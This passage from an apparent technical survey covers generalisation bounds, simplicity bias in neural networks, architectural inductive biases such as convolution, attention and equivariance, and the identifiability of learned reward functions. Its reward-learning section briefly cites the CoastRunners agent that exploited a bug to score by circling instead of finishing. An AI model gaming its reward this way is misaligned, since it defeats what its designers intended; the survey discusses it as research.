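The bound also distinguishes real labels from random ones, which VC dimension cannot do. Ten thousand random labels from ten classes carry about 33,000 bits of information. A prior chosen in advance is unlikely to give much weight to a function that fits them, so the bound on the generalisation gap exceeds 1, which is uninformative because the gap can never be larger than 1.

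The countable bound is much looser for data that mix structure and noise. Suppose that 10% of 10,000 yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, and a network fits them all. Even if the prior strongly favours the underlying rule, recording which labels are wrong takes about 4,700 bits, so the bound can hardly fall below 0.40. The network's true error, measured on labels with the same noise, might be little more than 10%. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe work by Bartlett and others that suggests how this can happen. In some simple models, the learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which predicts well, and narrow spikes at the noisy points, which barely affect predictions elsewhere. The bound is consistent with this harmless memorising but does not predict it.

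Like the classical guarantees, this one covers only new inputs from the same source as the training examples. In the block learner's workshop, the colour rule can get as good a bound as the shape rule, and neither bound applies to a blue sphere.

### Measuring the preference of random networks

The bound holds for any prior, so it does not show which functions networks are more likely to compute. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured this on a small task. The inputs are the 128 strings of seven bits. A function labels each string 0 or 1, so there are $2^{128}$ functions, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$. They set the weights of a ten-layer network at random 100 million times, without training it, and recorded which function it computed each time. Each function's share of the draws estimates its prior probability.

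The researchers measured each function's complexity by writing out its 128 outputs in order and applying a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, the kind of method common file compressors use. With ordinary starting weights, the probability of a function of complexity $K$ fell roughly as $2^{-K}$.

How quickly probability falls with complexity matters because the number of functions of complexity $K$ grows roughly as $2^K$, so there are about $2^{80}$ times as many functions of complexity 100 as of complexity 20. If each function has probability $2^{-K}$, the two groups are equally likely overall. If each had probability $2^{-K/2}$ instead, each simple function would still be about a trillion times more likely than each complex one, but the complex group as a whole would be about a trillion times more likely than the simple group.

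Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions by increasing the spread of the random weights, $\sigma_w$. In networks with tanh activations, a large spread leads to a chaotic regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. At $\sigma_w = 1$, the randomly drawn functions were spread almost evenly over the levels of complexity. At $\sigma_w = 8$, they estimate that the simplest functions were still about $10^{25}$ times more probable than the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that the network mostly produced those.

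They then trained both kinds of network on 64 of the inputs until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64. On simple targets, the $\sigma_w = 8$ networks did much worse than the $\sigma_w = 1$ networks and typically learned functions more complex than the target. The $\sigma_w = 1$ networks typically learned functions simpler than the target. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that chose uniformly among the $2^{64}$ functions that fit did no better than chance, as expected from the counting argument in the previous section.

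In another test, they barred the learners from returning any function above a certain complexity, then raised that limit. Once the limit exceeded the target's complexity, raising it further made the uniform learner steadily worse but hardly affected the $\sigma_w = 1$ network. This directly supports Wilson's claim that a large hypothesis space does little harm to a learner with a strong enough preference.

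The spread of the starting weights might also affect how training proceeds, which leaves open how much the prior explains by itself. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, an earlier version of the paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) used Bayes' rule to predict the outcome of training. A function that is wrong on a fraction $\epsilon$ of inputs fits $m$ random examples with probability of about $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so one that is wrong on 10% of inputs has roughly a 0.1% chance of fitting 64 examples. Multiplying such probabilities by the measured prior gave a good prediction of how complex the trained networks' functions would be, for both values of $\sigma_w$.

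The evidence from larger tasks is less direct, because they are too big for the full Bayesian calculation. On CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a larger spread of starting weights again made networks generalise worse. Mingard and colleagues also found no way to strengthen the preference much, so their experiments test only the effect of weakening it.

### What the optimiser contributes

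Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, favours some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and has one training example, with input $(3, 1)$ and output 10. The weights $(3, 1)$ fit it, and so do $(0, 10)$ and infinitely many others. If the weights start at zero, every step of gradient descent changes them in proportion to the input, so training ends at $(3, 1)$, which has the smallest sum of squares of any solution. On the new input $(0, 1)$ this model predicts 1, while the model with weights $(0, 10)$ predicts 10. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same bias towards small weights holds for linear models in general.

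In practice, developers use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is noisy because it computes each step from a small random batch of examples. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) cites conflicting evidence on whether this noise matters. In one simplified kind of network, training favours solutions with few non-zero weights only when it is noisy, and researchers have seen a similar effect in deep networks trained with large steps. But when other researchers trained image networks and transformers with a lot of noise and then reduced it, the networks reached the same solution as networks trained with little noise throughout.

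A more radical view, the volume hypothesis, is that the optimiser hardly matters. On this view, most weight settings that fit the training data also generalise well, so almost any search will find a good one. Wilson leans towards this view. He cites experiments in which gradient descent without random batches did nearly as well as SGD, and one in which "guess and check", which draws random weights until some fit the data, did respectably.

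Later experiments gave conflicting results. Peleg and Hein found that guess and check generalised worse than SGD, while Yang and colleagues, who estimated the volumes with techniques from physics, found support for the hypothesis. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) noticed that Peleg and Hein had used at most 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues had used far more. Guess and check is impractical on larger training sets because almost no random network fits them. Pakman and colleagues therefore used a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations of training and test accuracy that it has already visited often. How strongly the walk must avoid each combination to visit them all equally often gives an estimate of how many networks have that combination.

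They did this for three small image networks on two datasets, with 30, 300 and 600 training images. The advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. So the optimiser seems to matter most when data are scarce, with the architecture's inductive bias dominating as data accumulate. The networks had at most about 150,000 weights, each restricted to $+1$ or $-1$, so these results are weak evidence about large language models.

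Pakman and colleagues also connect volume to simplicity. If random weights produce the target function with probability $p$, guess and check needs at most about $1/p$ draws on average to find a function that fits. It therefore chooses from roughly $1/p$ functions, and $\ln(1/p)$ replaces the logarithm of the class size in the classical bounds. Simple functions have a large $p$, so a simple target can be learned from few examples.

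Two optimisers that reach the same test score may still produce networks that behave differently on inputs from outside the test distribution. Comparing average accuracy can therefore miss differences like those in the Shampoo experiment from the first section.

### Whether simplicity explains generalisation

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that even if networks prefer simple functions, it doesn't follow that this is why they generalise. The classical theorems concern the capacity of a whole class of functions, and a class can have low capacity even if every function in it is complicated, as with the class built around $f_2$ in the previous section. Counting parameters does not measure capacity either. The curves $\sin(\alpha x)$ have only one parameter, $\alpha$, but their VC dimension is infinite, because a large $\alpha$ makes the curve oscillate fast enough to match any labels on suitably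 placed points.

The newer explanations appeal to properties of a single function, such as small weights, smoothness or a short description. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that connects any such property to good generalisation as classical theory connects low capacity to it. They argue that the word "simplicity" hides this gap by making a substantial assumption look like an application of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation that fits.

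The countable bound gives each function its own guarantee, as the theorem they say is missing would, but they reply that the strength of each guarantee depends entirely on the prior. The proof requires only that the weights be fixed in advance and sum to at most 1, so a person who gave $f_2$ a weight of one half before seeing any data would get an excellent guarantee for $f_2$ if it then fitted. The bound is tight for real networks because compressible functions happen to fit real data, a fact about the data that the theorem does not establish.

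Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same limit. With a soft preference over a universal class of functions, some function always fits the training data, but the preference prevents overfitting only if it suits the problem.

Wilson's bound can certify a particular network after training. If the network's file is short and its training error is low, its error on new inputs from the same source is probably low. This holds without assuming that the world is simple. But the bound doesn't explain why such a network exists. Wilson's answer is that real data are compressible, as the experiments by Goldblum and colleagues in the previous section indicate. Sterkenburg and colleagues regard this as the assumption that needs explaining. They seem to be right about that, but their objection doesn't invalidate the certificates.

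They consider several ways to defend the assumption. One is that the world itself is simple, but the success of machine learning cannot be evidence for this claim if the claim is meant to explain that success. Another is that people collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. A more modest defence works field by field. The philosophers Batterman and Woodward, for example, argue that photographs have particular statistical regularities which deep networks are well suited to exploit. This defence gives up on a general razor and suggests that a preference for simplicity will do badly in some fields.

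### When a preference for simplicity hurts

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predicted the label perfectly, and one was simpler than the rest. After training, they scrambled some of the features in the test data and measured how often a network still ranked a positive example above a negative one. The rate fell to about 0.5, which is chance, when they scrambled the simplest feature, but stayed at 1.00 when they scrambled all the others instead. Networks of several architectures had ignored every feature except the simplest.

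Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that earlier studies of simplicity bias relied on partly artificial datasets because nobody had a general definition of a "feature". They supply a definition and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer. Simplicity bias can also cause harm without an obvious shortcut in the data. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, found that a network can perform worse on one group of cases than another simply because that group is more complex for the network to learn, even when both are equally common in the training data.

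Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched for activation functions that suit each task better than ReLU. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed activation function, and an outer loop adjusted that function to improve accuracy on held-out data. For image classification, the search gained almost nothing, and when it started from ReLU it ended close to GeLU, another standard activation function. When the same networks had to predict the class as a number, outputting 7 for a picture of a 7, the learned activation functions were clearly better than ReLU, and networks using them computed more complex functions.

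On tables of data, such as electricity records, ordinary networks often do worse than decision trees, which can change their answer abruptly when one column changes slightly. Learned activation functions closed that gap across 16 datasets. The most accurate networks were simple on some of the datasets and complex on others. The learned functions also helped with arithmetic that wraps around, like the example with nineteen numbers. On one addition task, networks that used them reached high test accuracy about ten times faster than networks with ReLU.

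These networks were small, and Teney and colleagues accept that a preference for simplicity works well on average, but their results count against treating it as a general explanation of why networks generalise. The results also support Mingard's view that the preference comes largely from the architecture, since a new activation function was enough to change it.

One of their experiments recreates the coloured-blocks problem with images. Each training image joined a digit to a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with ReLU relied on the digit alone and scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Teney and colleagues found one activation function that led networks to favour the photograph and another that led them to favour the digit, though with enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler features. To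 find these functions, the researchers needed validation images in which only the chosen half predicted the label, just as the overseer in the workshop needed a blue sphere.

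## How does an architecture shape what is learned beyond the data?

A network's architecture determines how its weights combine with its inputs, and therefore how adjusting the weights to improve the output for one input changes the outputs for others. Suppose every training photograph shows an object in its left half, and the right half is black. Training adjusts the weights until the network handles those photographs well, but the network's output for an object in the right half depends on how the designer arranged the weights.

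### Convolution

In a fully connected layer, every output number has its own weight for every input number. If the layer turns a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels into another grid of that size, it has 784 inputs and 784 outputs, so it has 784 × 784 = 614,656 weights. A convolutional layer computes each output from a small patch of the image, for example 3 by 3 pixels, so each output needs only nine weights. If every output had its own nine, the layer would have about 7,000 weights. But the layer uses the same nine for every patch, which is called weight sharing, so it has only nine weights in total.

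Gradient descent changes each weight in the fully connected layer in proportion to the value of the pixel it multiplies. The pixels on the right are black during training, which means their value is 0, so their weights keep their random starting values and the layer responds arbitrarily to an object on the right. The convolutional layer uses the same nine weights across the whole image, so the weights trained on objects on the left also process the right, and the layer responds to an object in the same way wherever it is.

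The general property is equivariance. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, define a network $f$ as equivariant to a group of transformations if, for every transformation $g$ in the group and every input $x$,

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

For convolution, the transformations are shifts (translations). A one-dimensional filter that subtracts from each pixel the value of its left neighbour turns the row 0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0, 0. If the input moves one place to the right, the output does too. An image classifier usually needs invariance, where a shift leaves the output unchanged. One way to get it is to add up a layer's outputs over all positions.

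Weight sharing is a restriction bias, since no choice of the nine weights makes the layer treat the left and right sides of an image differently. Similarly, a network that is exactly invariant to rotation could never distinguish a 6 from a 9 that is the same shape upside down, however many labelled examples it had.

Practical image networks are only roughly equivariant, because they also contain steps that shrink the image or treat its edges differently. *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023) compares convolutional networks with vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention. The convolutional networks had more translation equivariance in their internal features, as their design suggests. They also had more rotation equivariance, which convolution does not build in.

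### Attention and positional encodings

A transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or pieces of words. From each token $i$, an attention layer computes three lists of numbers, a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, using the same weights for every token. The layer's output for token $i$ is a weighted average of the values:

$$\text{out}_i = \frac{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}\; v_j}{\sum_j e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}$$

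Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query vector, and token $j$ gets more weight when its key vector points in a similar direction to $q_i$. Softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1.

The formula doesn't depend on a token's position. In "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", the token "dog" averages the same three values with the same weights, so its output is the same. This suits the inputs Brehmer and colleagues use, the triangular faces of solid objects, which have no natural order, but it doesn't suit language. Most language models stop each token from attending to later ones, which gives some information about order, and their designers usually add positional encodings to supply the rest.

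The position encoding determines what happens at positions that never occurred in training. One common method learns a separate list of numbers for each position and adds it to the token there. If no training sequence has more than ten tokens, the list for position eleven keeps its random starting values, just as the weights on the black pixels did. Another method, ALiBi, lowers the attention score between two tokens in proportion to the distance between them. This rule applies at any distance, and it builds in the assumption that nearby tokens usually matter more.

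Length generalisation means succeeding on sequences longer than those in training. According to *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, positional encodings have only partly solved this problem, even for copying a list of symbols.

### Tuning a transformer to one task

For *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang, Saratchandran and Lucey investigated whether the standard transformer is the best design for any particular task. Between its attention layers, a transformer computes

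$$x \leftarrow W'\,\phi(Wx + b) + b'$$

where $W$, $W'$, $b$ and $b'$ are learned and $\phi$ is a fixed curve, usually GeLU. The researchers replaced $\phi$ with a linear spline, a chain of straight segments whose heights at about 120 points are adjustable. They also replaced softmax with an adjustable function built from another spline.

A spline trained alongside one set of weights might suit only those weights. The researchers therefore trained several networks in parallel, each starting from different random weights but all sharing the same splines. They adjusted the weights on most of the training data and the splines on the rest, typically a fifth. Then they froze the splines, discarded the weights and trained new networks from scratch. The splines were by then a fixed part of the design, as GeLU is, so any improvement came from a better inductive bias.

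The improvements were large on small algorithmic tasks. The tuned designs learned four-digit addition two to three times faster than the standard transformer, and did the same for nested arithmetic such as (2−(6−1))×3, using numbers that wrap around at 7. On some tasks, the standard transformer's accuracy and speed varied widely with the random seed, which sets the starting weights, and the tuned designs largely removed that variation. On some tasks, the standard transformer also fit its training data perfectly but made mistakes on new examples, and the tuned designs corrected this. The tuned designs also lost less accuracy on some tasks when the researchers made the networks narrower.

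In the copying test, the weights were trained on sequences of 2 to 10 symbols. A standard transformer failed completely on longer sequences, while one with ALiBi could copy sequences slightly longer than 10 symbols. The researchers then tuned the curves of an ALiBi transformer on lengths 2 to 15, still training its weights only on lengths up to 10. The tuned model copied longer sequences more accurately than plain ALiBi, including some of 16 to 20 symbols, though it did not solve the problem. The longer sequences affected the final network only through the shape of its curves. A designer can therefore give a network information about unfamiliar inputs without adding training examples for the weights.

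Most of these gains did not carry over to other tasks. A design tuned for addition also helped with adding numbers written backwards, but many designs did worse than the standard transformer on tasks they were not tuned for. The tasks are very narrow, and nobody has yet tried tuning one design for several of them at once.

The researchers repeated the experiment on children's stories, Shakespeare, Wikipedia and computer code. On the children's stories, the best tuned designs predicted the next token more accurately at eleven of twelve model sizes, but usually by less than one percentage point. Gains were relatively larger for code. Replacing softmax did not help, and searches that started from softmax stayed close to it. Designs tuned on one language dataset worked about as well on the others, including code.

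The standard transformer is close to a good design for language but far from one for arithmetic. These models are tiny by current standards, and the researchers accept that the differences may vanish with more data. Unlike weight sharing, a new curve acts mainly as a preference bias, which enough data can override.

### What a model of orbits has learned

Tuning a design on held-out data works when the designer can measure success. It is harder to find out what a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, will assume on a new task. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) propose a test for this called an inductive bias probe.

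The probe starts from a hypothesis about what the model has learned, which assigns a hidden state to each input. In one example, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and moves left, moves right or stays put at each step. The input is the list of moves, and the state is the agent's current position. "Right, right" and "right, right, right, left" are different inputs that both end at position 3.

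Vafa and colleagues give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and briefly train the model on a few labelled inputs. They repeat this with many random labellings. If the model relies on position, it should give the same label to any two inputs that end at the same place. Let $m_D(x)$ be the model's answer to input $x$ after training on the small dataset $D$, and $\phi(x)$ the state behind $x$. The two scores are then based on

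$$P\,[\,m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)=\phi(x')\,] \quad\text{and}\quad 1-P\,[\,m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\,]$$

The left-hand expression measures whether the model treats inputs with the same state alike, and the right-hand one measures whether it distinguishes inputs with different states. Both are needed because a model that gave every input the same label would score perfectly on the first.

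On the five-position line, every pretrained model's top prediction was always a legal move. But on a scale where 1 is perfect, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting position and 0.68 for distinguishing positions. An LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one token at a time and updates a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. The difference makes sense, since updating a running summary is a natural way to track a position.

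Their main example is planetary motion. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions in new systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. Then they trained it further to predict the force on each planet, which by Newton's law is

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $G$ is a constant, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and the sun, and $r$ is the distance between them. The force predictions were poor. Vafa and colleagues used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described them, and it returned a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. One made the force proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve distance at all. The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities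 as inputs, so the search itself was not to blame.

In the board game Othello, two different positions can allow the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues found that their Othello models tended to treat such positions alike. When they trained a model to draw the board, it often drew an incorrect board that still had the correct set of legal moves. The models had been trained to predict the next move, and the two boards are equivalent for that purpose. This training objective explains much of the failure, and the architecture affects how closely a model follows the objective.

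In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) argue that design choices explain why Vafa's transformer failed on orbits. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own random list of numbers, so neighbouring bins began no more alike than distant ones. Even after training on 20 billion tokens, the best linear readout of a coordinate from those lists had an $R^2$ of only about 0.86. A model that represents distances so badly can hardly compute a force that depends on distance.

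Liu and colleagues fed a transformer the coordinates as plain numbers. They also added noise to the past positions during training, so that the model learned to recover from its own small errors. Then they varied how many past positions it could use. Two are enough for Newtonian mechanics, because over a short time step $\Delta t$

$$r_{t+1} \approx 2r_t - r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,(\Delta t)^2}{|r_t|^3}\,r_t$$

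where $r_t$ is now the planet's position relative to the sun and $M$ is the sun's mass. The first two terms give the place the planet would reach at constant velocity, and the last adds the sun's pull. A model with only two positions has to compute something like that pull. With a hundred positions, it can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue it, as the astronomer Johannes Kepler did before Newton.

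The trained networks differed in this way. With two positions, a linear readout recovered the force from a network's internal numbers with an $R^2$ of about 0.999, and the dimensions of the ellipse with about 0.9. With a hundred positions, the figures were roughly reversed. The ellipse-fitting networks predicted long stretches of orbit more accurately because they were less sensitive to noise. An engineer choosing by prediction error would therefore have rejected the design that computes forces.

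These results show that a simple design choice can change what a network represents. Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on the two-position network, so the results don't show whether it would apply Newton's laws to a new task. Vafa and colleagues object to readouts like these because information may be present in a network without affecting how it extrapolates. The task was also easier, since every simulated sun had the same mass.

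### The bitter lesson

Liu and colleagues describe their changes as minimal, but someone who had never heard of Newton's laws would have had little reason to limit the network to two positions. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) warns against relying on such knowledge, concluding that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run". He argues that researchers repeatedly build their understanding of a problem into their programs, which helps at first, but that general methods with more computing power later overtake these programs. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, and Go followed the same pattern twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

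Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving, while hand-built knowledge stays the same and often makes a method harder to scale. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale this way, and includes symmetries among the things designers should leave them to discover.

Later developments partly support his view. Sutton noted in 2019 that modern vision networks used little built-in structure beyond convolution and certain invariances. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that convolutional networks have since largely given way to designs with even less. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) describes a similar move in chemistry and biology. AlphaFold2, which predicts protein shapes, had equivariance in its architecture, but its successor AlphaFold3 does not. Developers of such systems often use data augmentation instead,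 training on randomly rotated copies of each example. At large scale this can perform about as well and is simpler to implement.

But even a general architecture has built-in assumptions. Brehmer and colleagues remark that even their plain transformer is "hardly" free of inductive biases, since it treats its inputs as an unordered set. Sutton's advice makes more sense as a preference for assumptions that hold across many problems, with the details left to the data. It can't be to build in nothing, because every learner needs some bias.

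Whether more specific assumptions stop paying off at scale is something experiments can test. Brehmer and colleagues trained two transformers to predict how solid objects move and collide. One of them had equivariance to rotations, reflections and translations built in. With little data, the plain transformer did much worse, but data augmentation closed that gap when training repeated the examples often enough. With plentiful data, the error of each fell with computing power $C$ roughly as

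$$L_{\text{plain}} = \frac{1.03}{C^{0.268}}, \qquad L_{\text{equivariant}} = \frac{0.14}{C^{0.236}}$$

Over the range tested, the equivariant model's error was about half the plain model's. By the first formula, the plain model needs about 13 times as much computing to halve its error. However, $C$ counts arithmetic operations, and models with equal counts differed in training time by up to a factor of ten, so the advantage could be much smaller in practice. The two exponents are statistically compatible, so the advantage shows no clear sign of growing or shrinking with scale.

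In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found that the advantage of building symmetry into an architecture grows with computing power. Their networks predicted the energy of a molecule, which stays the same when the molecule rotates, and the forces on its atoms, which rotate with it. Architectures with more elaborate forms of this built-in symmetry, called equivariance, had larger scaling exponents, and their advantage also grew when computing power was measured in hours of training. Penalising a plain network for breaking the symmetry did not give it the same benefit.

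This is direct evidence against Sutton's view that models should be left to learn symmetries, at least for one physical problem. But Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left plain transformers out of the comparison because they became unstable to train at scale. The plain networks they did test passed messages between neighbouring atoms, so the result may not apply to systems like AlphaFold3. Brehmer's largest training runs used about a millionth of the computing used to train the largest language models of 2024.

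### Choosing how much to build in

When a symmetry is exact and the designer is sure of it, as with the rotation of a molecule, there is a good case for building it into the architecture, especially if the system will have to handle inputs unlike its training data. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) reports that, across 410 image classifiers, better training methods and larger models or datasets improved equivariance more than an architectural fix designed for the purpose. But the classifiers were less equivariant on test images than on training images, and less still on images from other sources. A symmetry learned from examples can therefore weaken on inputs unlike those examples. An architecture that enforces the symmetry exactly guarantees it for every input, which matters for oversight.

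Enforcing a symmetry also has drawbacks. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that exactly equivariant models often need careful tuning and can be hard to train at scale. It also cites a finding that data augmentation can be more accurate than built-in equivariance when data are scarce, although equivariant models improve faster as data are added. This finding conflicts with the usual view that built-in structure helps most with small datasets, and the tutorial calls for more direct comparisons.

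One compromise is to start with a general architecture and add structure only where it fails. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (Domina, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) measured how well each layer of two transformer-based models followed rotational symmetry. The models had learned the symmetry to high accuracy from augmented data. Domina and colleagues located the remaining failures and added the least structure needed to correct them, which made the models more stable and accurate without losing much of their flexibility.

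Designers often know something weaker than a symmetry. In a table of data, for example, the answer may change abruptly with the day of the week but gradually with temperature. Teney and colleagues gave each column its own learned curve before an ordinary network processed it. This did better than a single curve shared across the network and sometimes beat decision trees. The designer had to assume only that columns differ, because each column's curve was learned from the data.

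If the designer cannot describe a task's structure at all, a standard transformer is a reasonable starting point for language, but the results on copying and arithmetic make it a doubtful default for other tasks. The designer then needs to test candidate designs on data from a wider range than the training set, such as longer sequences or a new task that depends on the same underlying state. Ordinary held-out data may not be enough, since Vafa's transformer predicted orbits almost perfectly but failed to learn the law of gravity.

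## From what set of candidates should a learned reward function be drawn?

A learned reward function should be drawn from a set that contains the reward people intend. Many rewards in that set will fit the same examples of what people do or choose, so the designer also has to add assumptions about how people choose and which features of a situation matter. A reward function scores each thing a system might do, and training pushes the system towards whatever scores well, including behaviour that nobody considered when collecting the examples. A wrong generalisation can therefore do more harm here than in a classifier.

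Developers learn rewards from people because hand-written rewards often go wrong. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) mentions the boat-racing game CoastRunners, in which a program found a bug that let it score highly by crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course. The next section covers how agents can acquire goals without an explicit reward model.

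### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from demonstrations. In each state $s$, the demonstrator takes an action $a$, arrives in a new state $s'$ and receives a reward $r(s,a,s')$. Its total reward is $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner observes the demonstrator's policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, and infers $r$ from it.

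For this it needs a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how rewards lead to actions. The simplest model assumes that the demonstrator always acts optimally. A more forgiving one, Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q^*(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a)$ is the total reward the demonstrator can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally, and $\beta$ controls how reliably the demonstrator picks the best action. If the demonstrator chooses between two actions worth 3 and 2, it picks the better one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 95% with $\beta = 3$.

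Developers of language models often learn rewards from comparisons instead. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose one. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that they choose A over B with probability

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta = 1$. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of $-\ln \sigma(r(A)-r(B))$ over all pairs, where A is the response people chose. The loss on a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the chosen response 2 points higher than the other, and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower.

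### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

A constant reward makes every policy optimal, since all policies then earn the same, so under the optimality model it fits any demonstrations. The Boltzmann model can usually rule it out, because a demonstrator with a constant reward would choose all actions equally often, and most demonstrators don't. When the reward is learned from comparisons, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, because the constant cancels in $r(A)-r(B)$. The constant can even differ between prompts, so we can't tell from the comparisons whether a good answer to one prompt is worth more than a good answer to another.

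Potential shaping is a less obvious way to change a reward without changing behaviour. Choose any function $\Phi$ that gives each state a number, and replace $r$ with $r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$. Over a whole series of states $s_0, s_1, s_2, \ldots$ the added terms cancel except for one:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left(\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The total changes by the same amount whatever the demonstrator does after $s_0$, so the same policies remain optimal. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for delivering a parcel. If $\Phi$ is minus the distance to the nearest door, the shaped reward also adds points for each step towards a door and subtracts points for each step away. Someone reading that reward might conclude that the robot is meant to stay near doors, but it would deliver parcels exactly as before.

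In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) worked out exactly which rewards remain possible after a learner observes a policy. If the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, these rewards differ only by potential shaping and by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. For example, if an action leads to a red room or a blue room with equal probability, a reward of 5 in either room gives the same policy as a reward of 10 in the red room and 0 in the blue one. This ambiguity is harmless if the reward is used only in the environment where it was learned, because all the candidates rank every policy there in the same order.

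### Taking a reward to a new environment

People usually want to use a learned reward somewhere new, where the candidates can disagree badly. If the red and blue rooms are equally likely, a reward of 1,005 in the red room and −995 in the blue one averages 5, as does a reward of 5 in either room. If the probability of reaching the red room rises to 51%, the first average becomes 25 and the second stays at 5. Larger numbers would give a larger gap. Skalse and Abate prove that after any change in the transition probabilities, however small, the rewards that fit the original behaviour can differ as much as their measure of distance allows.

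A change in the discount has a similar effect. If the demonstrator's discount is $\gamma_1$ and the new system's is $\gamma_2$, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the total includes the remainder

$$(\gamma_1 - \gamma_2)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma_2^{\,t-1}\,\Phi(s_t)$$

Even when the two discounts are nearly equal, this remainder can outweigh the original reward, because $\Phi$ can be as large as we like.

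These results cover every reward that fits, including absurd ones. A learner biased toward small numbers would choose 5 and 5 over 1,005 and −995, and its choice would transfer well if the intended reward were also small. The demonstrations don't favour either pair, so that success would depend on the learner's inductive bias.

### Planners and rewards

So far, we have assumed that the learner is given the rule by which the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They use the term "planner" for whatever turns a reward into a policy, including all of a person's biases and mistakes. A person with planner $p$ and reward $R$ follows the policy $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the learner is given $\pi$ exactly, so it can predict what the person would do in any situation and further observation is useless. It still has to infer $p$ and $R$ from $\pi$.

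In one of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have worked out that four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand. Both explanations predict the call, but they give her opposite rewards.

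Every reward, even one that is zero everywhere, can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy $\pi$, because a planner can ignore its reward and always return $\pi$. Another pair that produces $\pi$ is a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that the person never makes mistakes. If we reverse the signs, so that the reward is $-1$ for whatever the person does and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, the pair still produces $\pi$, but it implies that the person does everything wrong.

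Unlike in the no-free-lunch results, a preference for simplicity doesn't help here. A very short program can produce $\pi$ from any planner and reward that fit it, by running the planner on the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Each of the absurd pairs consists of $\pi$ and a few lines of code, so it is about as simple as possible. Negating the reward in any pair and having the planner negate it again gives the same behaviour and barely changes the pair's length, so simplicity can't distinguish what a person wants from what they want to avoid.

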